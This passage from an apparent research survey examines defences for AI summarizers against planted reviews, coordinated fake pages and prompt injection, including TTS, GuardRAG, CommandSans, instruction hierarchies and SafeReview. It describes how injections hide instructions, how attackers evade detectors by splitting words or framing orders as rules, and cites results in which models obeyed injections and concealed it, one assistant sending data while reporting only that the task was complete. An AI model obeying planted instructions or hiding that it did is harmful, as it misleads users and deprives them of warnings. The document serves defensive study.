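| Planted reviews withstood | Lowest safe threshold | Supporters needed if planted reviews are extra | Supporters needed if planted reviews displace them |
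|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Thus only claims that nearly every customer makes can be protected against four planted reviews out of ten. RobustRAG's setting for biographies already drops a detail that appears in three of ten answers. A threshold can also help an attacker who wants to hide a complaint. If the threshold is three and exactly three reviews support the complaint, the attacker only has to displace one of them.

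ReliabilityRAG, by contrast, keeps all ten reviews if the other eight don't mention heat, because nothing contradicts the two that do. But if the eight say that the battery stays cool, the method removes the two warnings, even though they may come from customers with a faulty batch. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, and that when several views are valid it may present only the one that the highest-ranked pages support. RAGSentinel has a more basic problem with minority reports, because it never passes on more than half of an even number of pages, so it discards at least five of ten reviews even when there is no attack.

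A planted claim that contradicts nothing, such as an invented brand at the end of a list of recommendations, also passes ReliabilityRAG's check. Shen and colleagues tested a related trick, in which the planted page led the model to give the true and false answers as alternatives. When this page was placed first among 50, it entered the selected set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually picked the true alternative. A summary of recommended products wouldn't have this protection, because it can include both.

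Xiang and colleagues list summarization among the tasks where their method still loses too much quality even when there is no attack. They also leave open how to handle questions that require combining facts from several pages. Many summaries must combine facts this way, for instance when one review describes a fault and another explains that it affects only the older model.

### Fixed fields for product reviews

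A summary that reports counts can limit each review's influence without deleting rare complaints. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues outline a version of separate processing for product reviews that makes this possible. For each review, a model records only whether it fits fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The next step combines these entries without receiving the wording of the reviews, so a hidden instruction can't reach it.

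A planted review can still claim every advantage on the list, but the researchers point out that an ordinary glowing review can too. If 20 of 100 reviews are planted, they can change the count in any category by at most 20. This guarantee is modest, but it holds whatever the attacker writes and doesn't require the genuine reviews to agree.

If the categories include overheating, the summary could state that two of ten reviews report it, and readers could judge for themselves. Otherwise, the warning disappears in the first step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that users may not think of the right categories for a product they don't know, and suggest asking a model to propose them. Basing those proposals on the type of product would be safer than basing them on the reviews, since planted reviews could influence the list. A fixed list will also miss unanticipated faults, which are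 often the ones buyers most need to hear about.

Reporting counts does not establish whether the two reviews are genuine. Two sets of ten reviews could have identical wording even if two customers described a real fault in one set and a competitor invented both reports in the other. A summarizer that sees only the text has to treat the two sets alike, so no rule for combining reviews can keep the real warning and reject the false one. Distinguishing them requires information about the reviewers, such as proof of purchase or account history.

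## Weighting sources by reputation and by agreement

The text of a review may not show whether a customer or a competitor wrote it, but a summarizer can consider who published each source and whether other sources agree. Source weighting uses this information to give some sources less influence or exclude them. Developers can build such weights into a system, but language models already favour some sources without being instructed to.

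### Preferences that models already have

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these preferences in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used facts about invented people, places and products, so no model could know the answers. Each model received two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's profession, and had to choose between the two versions. In some runs the tables had no sources. In others, each table carried the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The preference for the source of table A is

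P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. The team averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models also favour answers by position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, although anyone can buy followers. The best response would have been to say that the sources conflict. When the team added an option saying that the question had no answer, nine of the models gave it an average probability below 13%.

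Models have similar preferences among real websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers, and had each model search the web and choose from the results. To separate a preference for a site from a preference for better items, they compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target.

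An item's site often mattered more than how many requirements the item met. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the median rate of choosing the worse item was 68%, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. When the team put different site names on the same items, every model chose an item more often under the name of a favoured site. Favoured sites may also have had advantages that the requirements missed, which could explain part of the gap.

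This experiment had no attacker, but it shows how much a planted page could gain from a favoured site's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports that models treat a source's brand name and web address alike as long as the two look similar. Models might therefore give an imitation of a trusted address some of the weight they give the real one.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

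Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition could overcome a model's preference for government agencies over social media users. They compared three ways of giving the users' version more support.

| Support for the users' version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together on one table | 6.2 points |

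All the models switched to the users' version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government agency. They were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. This could help explain why FORGE's invented brands did so much better on three pages than on one.

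Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained Gemma 3 4B so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the same answers the original model gave when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points in a comparison between tables attributed to government agencies and tables without a source. The preference for the agencies fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

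The training may also make the model discount genuine corroboration. After training, the model responded more similarly to two users with separate tables and two users named on one table. The experiment was very different from ordinary summarization, since the models read tables and chose an answer without reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues say they do not know whether their method works in more realistic settings.

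### Reputation scores and forged labels

Instead of relying on a model's preferences, a developer can set the weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight λ for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ

The weight is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government documents, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A forum post therefore has to match the question about 2.4 times as closely as a peer-reviewed paper to get the same score. The researchers chose these values by judgement rather than estimating them from data.

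They tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. Weighting documents by type of source doesn't take their subject into account, so this gain probably depends on the test collection, in which the relevant documents seem to have come mostly from trusted types of source.

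The weights only slightly reduced the number of false documents in the top five, from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This was an easy test, because all the false documents carried labels with low weights. An attacker who could give them a trusted label would avoid the penalty, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge.

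Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured the effect of a forged label. They studied systems that retrieve news, condense it into bullet points and estimate the probability of an event. For each of 500 questions, they added five invented articles to a collection of 17.4 million. With one small Qwen model, the articles pushed the estimate across 50% in 74% of the questions where it had been on the other side. Five balanced articles on the same subject did so in 30%. Both rates include runs in which the system did not retrieve the articles.

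An allow-list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the collection reduced the rate from 74% to 14%, about what random variation between runs would produce, without reducing accuracy on clean input. But when the invented articles carried the names of publishers on the list, the rate was 77%.

The publisher's name made almost no difference to the model's estimates, which moved by 0.215 on average when the articles appeared to come from major news agencies and by 0.212 when they appeared to come from obscure sites. Schuster and colleagues did find source preferences in the same version of Qwen, but they showed the source beside each disputed fact and forced the model to choose. Lu and Zhang's system may lose the publisher's name when it condenses the articles. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's preference for reputable sources will last through every step of a longer process.

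A system that fetches a page itself has the page's address, which is harder to forge than a label in a downloaded collection. However, the address identifies the site, not the author. Giving a forum a high weight therefore also gives more weight to comments planted there, while giving it a low weight reduces the influence of genuine customers. An allow-list based on how much a site publishes could also admit the sites of the Pravda network.

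### Truthful Text Summarization

Another approach is to weight sources by how well they agree, which requires no labels. Jiang and colleagues, from Google Research and Harvard, do this with a method called Truthful Text Summarization (TTS). They adapted it from peer prediction, a branch of game theory that rewards people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth, by comparing each person's reports with those of others. TTS has five steps:

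1. A model writes a draft summary and splits it into short factual claims. TTS judges each source on claims from a draft that did not use that source, so an author can't choose the claims. To save computation, the software divides the sources into two random groups and judges each group on the other's claims.
2. The model records whether each source supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no stance.
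3. The software compares the stances of every pair of sources and gives each source a score.
4. It removes the sources below a threshold, which is 0.06 in the main experiments.
5. The model writes a new summary from the remaining sources.

Counting agreements alone would reward sources that contradict everything, because they always agree with one another. TTS therefore subtracts the agreement between two sources on different claims. For sources i and j and K claims, the score is

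score(i, j) = (1/K) · Σₖ [S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ)]

where rᵢₖ is the stance of source i on claim k, and l and m are two different claims that the software picks by shuffling the list. S is 1 if both stances are "supports" or both are "contradicts", and 0 otherwise. A source's final score is its average over all the other sources.

Suppose the newspaper and the parks department from the earlier example take the following stances on four claims. To keep the calculation simple, l and m are the next two claims in the list, returning to the first after the fourth.

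| Claim k | Newspaper | Parks department | Agreement on claim k | Agreement between different claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The park is closed | Supports | Supports | 1 | Claims 2 and 3: 0 |
| 2. A storm damaged the park | Supports | Supports | 1 | Claims 3 and 4: 1 |
| 3. Tonight's concert will go ahead | Contradicts | Contradicts | 1 | Claims 4 and 1: 0 |
| 4. The gates opened at nine | Contradicts | Contradicts | 1 | Claims 1 and 2: 1 |

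The score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Two pages that contradict every claim would also agree on all four, but they would agree just as often when one page's stance on a claim is compared with the other's stance on a different claim, so their score would be (4 − 4)/4 = 0. The ticket seller's page takes the opposite stance to the newspaper on every claim, so their score is (0 − 2)/4 = −0.5. With so few claims, the result depends on how the software shuffles them, but the shuffling matters less with more claims.

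### What the theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected score of two sources is

2π(1 − π) · αᵢ · αⱼ · ηᵢ · ηⱼ

where π is the share of claims that are true and α is the probability that a source takes a stance. The informativeness η is the probability that a source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. It is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one whose stances have nothing to do with the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. (For simplicity, this version of the formula treats α and η as the same for every claim.)

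The theorems concern authors who want the summary to include their page and must spend effort to check facts. As the number of claims grows, an author who checks the facts and reports them truthfully becomes almost certain to be included. No other strategy does better, and any strategy that ignores the facts does worse. With a suitable threshold, truthful reporting also does better than misreporting a substantial share of the claims.

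A further theorem gives the number of claims the guarantee requires. Truthful sources scored about 0.107 in one of the main experiments, and at that score the theorem requires at least 4,700 claims to ensure that an author who misreports half of them gains no more than a tenth of the value of inclusion. A summary has far fewer claims. The calculation is pessimistic, so TTS may work well with fewer, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. A variant in which the probability of inclusion rises steadily with the score avoids this requirement, though the team did not use it in the main experiments.

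The proofs also assume that the claims are independent of one another and that the other sources are informative on average. They further assume that, once the truth of a claim is fixed, one source's stance does not make another's more likely. Sources may therefore agree because they observed the same facts, but not because they copied or coordinated.

The theorems also assume that authors care only about being included in the summary. A truthful page would get the ticket seller into the summary but sell no tickets, so the theorems do not show that honesty is the seller's best strategy.

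The seller could also tell the truth about almost everything. If a source misreports a share φ of the claims at random, its expected score falls by a factor of 1 − 2φ. A source that would otherwise score 0.107 could misreport about a fifth of the claims and still pass the threshold of 0.06. A claim that no other source mentions does not affect the score, so an otherwise accurate page that adds an invented brand would probably pass.

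This tolerance is also useful because a source can contribute unique information as long as it does not contradict the others too often, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If two reviewers report that a power bank overheats but otherwise agree with the other customers, TTS can keep both reviews and their warning, unlike a rule that requires a minimum number of supporters.

### Results with outnumbered attackers

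The main experiments used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news and drugs. For each question, a Gemini model wrote seven sources. Four were detailed paraphrases of the correct reference text, and one was a short correct answer. The other two gave the same false answer, one as an ordinary article and the other with planted instructions. Every input included all seven sources, so every run was exposed to the attack.

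| Method | Natural Questions: correct answers | ClashEval: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to keep only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rewritten from claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but the conditions favoured TTS. The ordinary summaries came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025 that usually gave a wrong answer even though five of the seven sources were correct. A newer model might follow the planted instructions less often, leaving TTS fewer errors to correct. The four detailed sources also agreed on nearly every fact because they paraphrased the same text, whereas real pages on a subject overlap much less.

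A smaller test used real web pages for 43 questions, though the team planted instructions in one page per question and wrote a deceptive page where necessary. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, a difference of about eight questions. The scores separated the sources less clearly than in the main experiments. The deceptive page averaged 0.047, and the four truthful pages averaged between 0.049 and 0.065, with only one above 0.06.

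A fixed threshold is a problem when the sources have little to disagree about. If more than about 97% of the claims are true, 2π(1 − π) is below 0.06, so even perfect sources would be expected to fail. An operator would need a rule for this case, such as keeping all the sources when none passes. The main experiments do not test this, because every set of sources included two false ones.

Jiang and colleagues also tested TTS on a set that included three truthful sources, one source with planted instructions, and four uninformative sources that contradicted every claim. An ordinary summary was correct for 7.7% of the ClashEval questions. A method that scored sources by how often they agreed with the majority reached only 9.5%, because it gave the four uninformative sources the highest scores. TTS gave them scores close to zero and reached 74.2%.

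For this test, the team lowered the threshold to 0.01. The truthful sources averaged only 0.03, so the usual threshold would have removed most of them. An operator would not know in advance which value to use. The four uninformative pages worked by instructing the model to record a contradiction for every claim, which it evidently did, so the step that records stances is also open to planted instructions.

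TTS costs about $0.07 per question with seven sources, mostly because the model has to compare each source with each claim. That is a lot for a free search engine that handles billions of queries. Jiang and colleagues suggest running TTS on only some queries and using the results to build a reputation for each source.

### Sources that tell the same lie

The four uninformative sources failed because their stances did not vary with the claims. A better-organized attacker would have all the pages support the same false claims and contradict the true ones. Each page then has an informativeness of −1. The product of two such values is +1, so a pair of these pages gets the same score as a pair of accurate sources.

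In the park example, each pair of honest pages scores 0.5, each pair of the seller's pages scores 0.5, and each mixed pair scores −0.5. With h honest pages and s pages from the seller, the averages are

honest page: 0.5 · (h − 1 − s) / (h + s − 1)

seller's page: 0.5 · (s − 1 − h) / (h + s − 1)

| Honest pages | Seller's pages | Score of each honest page | Score of each seller's page | Pages above 0.06 |
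|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.30 | The honest pages |
| 3 | 2 | 0.00 | −0.25 | None |
| 3 | 5 | −0.21 | 0.07 | The seller's pages |

With five pages, the seller outvotes the honest sources and TTS removes them, and the second summary does not mention a disagreement. The attack breaks the assumption that sources are independent, because the seller's pages agree for a reason other than the truth. It also breaks the assumption that the other sources are informative on average. In the main experiments, the two sources with the same false answer were also a coordinated group, but five correct sources outnumbered them.

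Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates before scoring. That would catch copied articles, but an attacker can easily have a language model write five different ones. They acknowledge that if ten sources make a claim and one contradicts it, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the dissenting source.

They therefore propose combining agreement with reputation, so that agreement with a trusted source counts for more. In the example with three honest pages and five from the seller, suppose the operator uses Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights and the seller's pages are all on forums. The parks department then has a weight of 0.90, the newspaper 0.75, the resident's blog 0.50 and each of the seller's pages 0.40. All eight pages score below zero, so the weights stop the seller from taking over the summary but don't raise the honest pages above zero. Lower weights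 for forums would raise them, but would also penalize genuine forum posts.

An attacker could also exploit reputations based on past agreement by publishing accurate pages on many subjects to earn a high weight, then using that weight to promote one false claim that matters. The theorems don't address this strategy because they cover only a single question. Jiang and colleagues leave repeated interactions to future work.

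Requiring corroboration at least makes an attack harder. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which studies fake news articles in forecasting systems, notes that an attacker would need several sources instead of one. Counting near-identical articles as a single source would prevent the attacker from meeting the requirement with copies. Nobody has measured how much genuine news such a rule would discard.

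### Treating agreement as a warning sign

GuardRAG instead treats close agreement as a sign of coordination. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. Each group then gets a suspicion score:

relevance to the question × log(number of documents + 1) × compactness

Compactness is higher when the documents are closer to the centre of their group. The system removes the group with the highest score if that group has at least three documents.

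This worked well in the researchers' tests, where five of the ten documents were planted and supported the same false answer. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 0% to 8% of all runs, depending on the set of questions, compared with 23% to 40% without a defence and 37% to 46% with ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest group of consistent documents. However, the planted documents were unusually easy to group, because in 896 of 900 cases they were closer to one another than to the honest documents.

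The researchers also tried attacks designed to evade GuardRAG. Splitting the five documents into two groups hardly helped the attacker, succeeding in 6% of runs. But when the attacker could test documents against the defence and choose the best combination, the attack succeeded in 23% of runs, compared with 77% without GuardRAG. GuardRAG never removes a group of only one or two pages, so an attacker with that few doesn't need to evade it, and the single forum comments in WARP would pass.

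The greater risk is losing honest sources. *GuardRAG* reports a test with no attacker, in which paraphrases of correct passages were added to the documents. The system removed 36% of the honest documents, and accuracy fell from 90% with the original documents to 72%. Exact copies did not lower accuracy, because the system removes duplicates before it looks for groups. An attacker could also paraphrase a true report to make the genuine version look coordinated.

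In one case, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four genuine ones correctly named Lehigh County. GuardRAG grouped all nine together because they were alike in nearly everything but the county name, and removed them, leaving only an apartment advertisement. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory, but memory would not have helped with a recent event, such as a park closing that morning.

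TRACE, another detector, has the same difficulty. It looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur in several documents. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that it caught about 88% of attacks in a balanced setting and raised false alarms for 13% of ordinary clean questions. The false alarm rate was 39% for 17 questions on which at least three genuine passages supported the same answer. The researchers say TRACE detects agreement but can't tell whether it is genuine, and recommend it only as a first check.

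TTS and GuardRAG could therefore treat the same sources in opposite ways, and each works only when its assumption about agreement is right. The four detailed sources in the main TTS experiments are paraphrases of one text, so GuardRAG might well remove them as a coordinated group. TTS would keep five planted articles that outnumber the honest ones.

Information about who controls the sources would help. A system with data showing that one organization runs all the Pravda sites could count them as one source, however differently they word a story. Such information is often incomplete, as GDI's list of propaganda sites apparently was. *One Fabrication Is Enough* suggests giving more weight to pages that have been in the search index for longer, but does not test this. Such weighting would penalize breaking news, and a source's age does not prove its honesty, as the long-standing accounts in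 the suspected r/biohackers campaigns suggest.

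## Detecting planted instructions and training summarizers to report them

Source weighting can reduce a planted page's influence, but the user still doesn't learn that someone tried to change the summary. If the page contains a planted instruction, a system could find and report it. Suppose the ticket seller's events page includes a hidden instruction for AI systems not to mention the storm. A summarizer can respond in four ways.

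| Response | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Obey the instruction | The park is open. |
| Leave it out silently | The park is closed because of storm damage. |
| Strip it before the model reads the page | The park is closed because of storm damage. |
| Report it | The park is closed because of storm damage. A page selling concert tickets contains hidden text telling AI systems not to mention the storm. |

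The last three answers are all correct, but only the one that reports the instruction gives the user a reason to distrust the seller's other statements, such as the promise that tonight's concert will go ahead. A model can also report an instruction and follow it anyway, so a test has to score the two separately.

### Removing instructions addressed to AI systems

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) applies an old rule of computer security, that data should not contain instructions for the machine. A small model marks each token of a source that belongs to an instruction to an AI system, and software deletes the marked tokens and passes on the rest. Because the small model can only label text, it is hard for an attacker to give it orders.

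The tool's training data contains no attacks. The team took 4,000 samples from two public collections, one of tool use and one of ordinary requests and answers, and had GPT-4 mark every passage addressed to an AI system. For example, GPT-4 marks a line telling John's email assistant to forward his bank statements, but not an email asking John to post his application. The team manually checked batches of 100 samples and found errors in fewer than 5%. An extended version of the tool is also trained on 5,431 artificial samples that contain attacks.

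In a test of news summarization with GPT-4o, where every source contained a planted instruction, the method cut the attack success rate from 61.5% to 3.5%. The extended version cut it to 9.5%. Most of the improvement came from the choice of what to label. A comparable model that the team trained to find only malicious instructions left the rate at 62.0%, and an existing detector that blocks suspicious text left it at 63.0%. On questions about computer code, the method barely lowered the success rate (from 35.5% to 35.0%) because it removed the instructions but left the malicious code.

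Das and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms by counting how many of 97 office and travel tasks an assistant could still complete when nobody attacked it. With the tool, the share completed fell from 88.7% to 84.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rose slightly for GPT-4o. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 79.4% to 68.0%, a loss of 11 tasks. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the tool does not impair the assistant. The blocking detector was far worse, and GPT-4o completed only 7.2% of the tasks with it.

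The team also invited experts to attack an assistant that summarized a user's emails about a bank. Each attacker could plant one email, knew the assistant's code and could see which passages the tool had deleted. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without the tool and 2.8% with it. Most of the successful attackers broke up important words so that the labelling model missed them. Only one of about 360 submissions succeeded by rewording the instruction as a compliance rule set by a third party, but this is the more serious problem because a text that describes a rule may contain no instruction to delete.

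CommandSans does not report anything to the user, but it could. The attackers' screen already displayed the deleted passages, and a summarizer could list them below its summary.

### Judging each sentence in context

Whether a sentence is suspicious often depends on where it appears. "Send the payment to this account" is normal in an invoice and strange in a restaurant review. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, therefore describe each sentence s by two vectors:

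φ(s) and φ(q, d) − φ(q, d without s)

Here q is the user's request, d is the document and φ converts text into a vector. The first vector represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together. A small classifier uses both vectors to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and software deletes the sentence if that probability exceeds 50%.

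A language model wrote the training data, using examples from the banking, messaging and travel tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants. The model produced documents, requests and attackers' goals separately, and the researchers inserted the attacks between randomly chosen sentences, which gave them 24,665 labelled examples. They tested the detector with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder test with different tasks.

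| Measure | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, with detector | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 65.8% | 57.6% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Success rate of fixed attacks | 59.6% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| Success rate of adaptive attacks | 52.5% | 8.0% | 35.1% | 8.6% |

The AgentDyn results better indicate performance on new material, because the training examples came from the same three kinds of task as the AgentDojo results. For the adaptive attacks, another model rewrote each attack over six rounds, seeing after each attempt whether it had worked.

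False alarms caused the drop in completed tasks, but the size of the drop is uncertain. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, and the assistant completed 22 of them with the usual threshold. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%, the detector deleted fewer sentences, but the assistant completed only 14 tasks. Deleting less should have helped, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

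The researchers also trained the detector on paraphrased attacks. One setting stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo. They call the drawback modest, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn it fell to 3.3%, which would make the assistant useless. They recommend choosing the setting separately for each kind of work.

The detector deletes whole sentences, so it also removes any information that shares a sentence with an instruction, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can edit a page, such as a wiki article, might exploit this by adding an instruction to a sentence they want removed, and the user would not see the instruction or the missing fact.

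### Ranking instructions by their origin

Developers can also train the summarizer itself to give instructions different authority depending on where they come from. Wallace and colleagues introduced this idea, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. In OpenAI's current version, the company's own instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and finally any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule by going through the ranks from the top:

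Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

B is the set of answers still allowed, and Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at rank i. If the user asks for an accurate summary and a page contains an instruction to write a false one, no answer satisfies both, so the page's instruction has no effect.

To train a model on this rule, the team gave it simple high-ranking instructions, such as never to reveal a PIN. A second model tried to make the first disobey by writing a lower-ranking message, which it could revise after each failure. A short program checked whether each answer followed the higher-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded the first model for answers that did.

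Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test. Human attackers who could keep refining their messages defeated the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. Adding a second model to check the trained model's answers lowered the attackers' success rate to 7.1%. The trained model did not refuse harmless requests much more often, but its answers in ordinary conversation were slightly less popular.

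In this training, an answer that silently ignores the lower-ranking message earns the full reward, so the model gains nothing by also reporting the message. In some tasks a warning could even lose the reward, because the high-ranking instruction requires exactly one line of output or a strict data format. Nobody has measured whether this makes models less likely to warn users in other situations.

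The rule as written also fails to cover instructions that are compatible with the user's. A hotel's page could ask AI systems to mention its pool first, and a summary that did so would still satisfy a user who asked for a comparison of hotels. Collu and colleagues similarly phrased their planted text as an extra preference. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking beyond the usual three or four levels. More levels could help a system distinguish a company's own manual from a forum comment, but they would not address compatible instructions like the hotel's.

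### Training an attacker and a defender together

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial training to peer review. The attacker, a small Qwen model, writes 8 to 12 sentences of planted instructions for a given paper. Its reward is how much the instructions raise the paper's rating from the defender, DeepReviewer-14B. The defender then learns, when given the altered paper, to prefer the review it wrote for the clean copy over the one it wrote under attack. The attacker next trains against the improved defender, and the cycle repeats.

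The team trained on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested on 1,286 ICLR papers. The table shows how often the defender accepted papers that deserved rejection when they contained planted instructions. The original model accepted 30.1% of the papers that deserved rejection when they contained no planted instructions.

| Attacker | Original model | After one round of training | After repeated rounds (SafeReview) |
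|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

Against the two Qwen attackers, most of the improvement came from the first round, and the repeated rounds that distinguish SafeReview added only one or two percentage points. They improved the ranking of the papers more, raising its correlation with human scores under the first attack from 0.343 after one round to 0.409 with SafeReview. The defender still fell well short of normal behaviour, but the training did not harm its reviews of clean papers.

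The trained attacker also worked on commercial models that were not used in its training. It raised the average rating from 5.24 to 7.41 with Gemini 3 Flash and from 5.56 to 6.17 with GPT-5.4. In the earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues, a simple instruction had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's decisions, so a model's resistance to simple attacks is weak evidence of its resistance to optimized ones.

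SafeReview trains the defender to leave out the planted text without reporting it. The preferred review describes a clean paper, so it can't mention the planted instruction. A review that exposed the author's cheating would be further from that training target, though an editor would probably prefer it.

The paper's comparison with PromptGuard 2, a detector from Meta, shows how scoring can count a correct warning as an error. Xin and colleagues gave the lowest rating to every paper that PromptGuard flagged. They report that PromptGuard wrongly rejected 88.1% of the good papers, and conclude that it can't distinguish attacks from legitimate content. But this was a test under attack, so the good papers apparently contained planted instructions too, and PromptGuard was right to flag them. The rejections resulted from the decision to reject every flagged paper, and a system that reported the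 instruction and still reviewed the paper would have avoided them.

### What public attack tests count

Competitions in which people try to attack AI systems come closer to measuring whether models report planted instructions, because some require the attack to stay hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and two government institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks for their urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

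In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final answer also met conditions such as showing no sign of the attack. Success rates over all attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are upper limits for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

The competition also provides some evidence on how often a model's answer reveals that it followed planted instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in 53% of those its answer also met the conditions for concealment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second figure was 24%. Most of the remaining answers contained some clue, but that doesn't mean the model was warning the user. An assistant might mention that it had marked an email as read because it considered that part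 of its job. The judges did not record whether models that resisted told the user about the planted text.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a new model, describes the scenarios as tests of whether planted instructions can cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or unintended payments. Other evaluations also usually score whether the attacker achieves their goal. The main results of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which include a contest on AgentDojo tasks, depend only on whether the attacker's task succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an attack as failed whether the model warns about the instruction, refuses it or merely quotes it. Scores of this kind don't measure how often a model warns its users.

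Two other works treat disclosure as a goal. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a separate model that checks sources and answers, is instructed to output any planted instruction it finds, even if the answer is unaffected. An operator could pass that output on to the user. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) checked whether an assistant that had obeyed an attack told the user. Only one of 43 attacks on the undefended model, GPT-5.6-terra, succeeded. In that case, the assistant sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was complete. One case is too few to estimate how often assistants disclose such attacks, but Shaw's proposal to judge defences partly by whether they report the attacks they block would fill a gap.

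| Method or test | Response it trains or measures | Does it reward or score a report to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Stripping beforehand | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Stripping beforehand | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Not obeying | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Leaving out silently | No, the preferred review can't contain one |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Obeying, usually without leaving signs | Only signs of an attack that worked |
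| Shaw | Obeying, and admitting it | Only for attacks that worked |
| *AgentWatcher* | Detection by a separate monitor | It reports to the operator |

### How often models mention planted instructions

The best evidence on whether models report planted instructions in their summaries comes from a test with real web pages by Khodayari and colleagues. Besides checking whether models obeyed the planted instruction, they read all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had pointed it out. The commercial models did so in 25.1% of runs, medium-sized open models in 20.7%, large ones in 13.8% and small ones in 4.8%.

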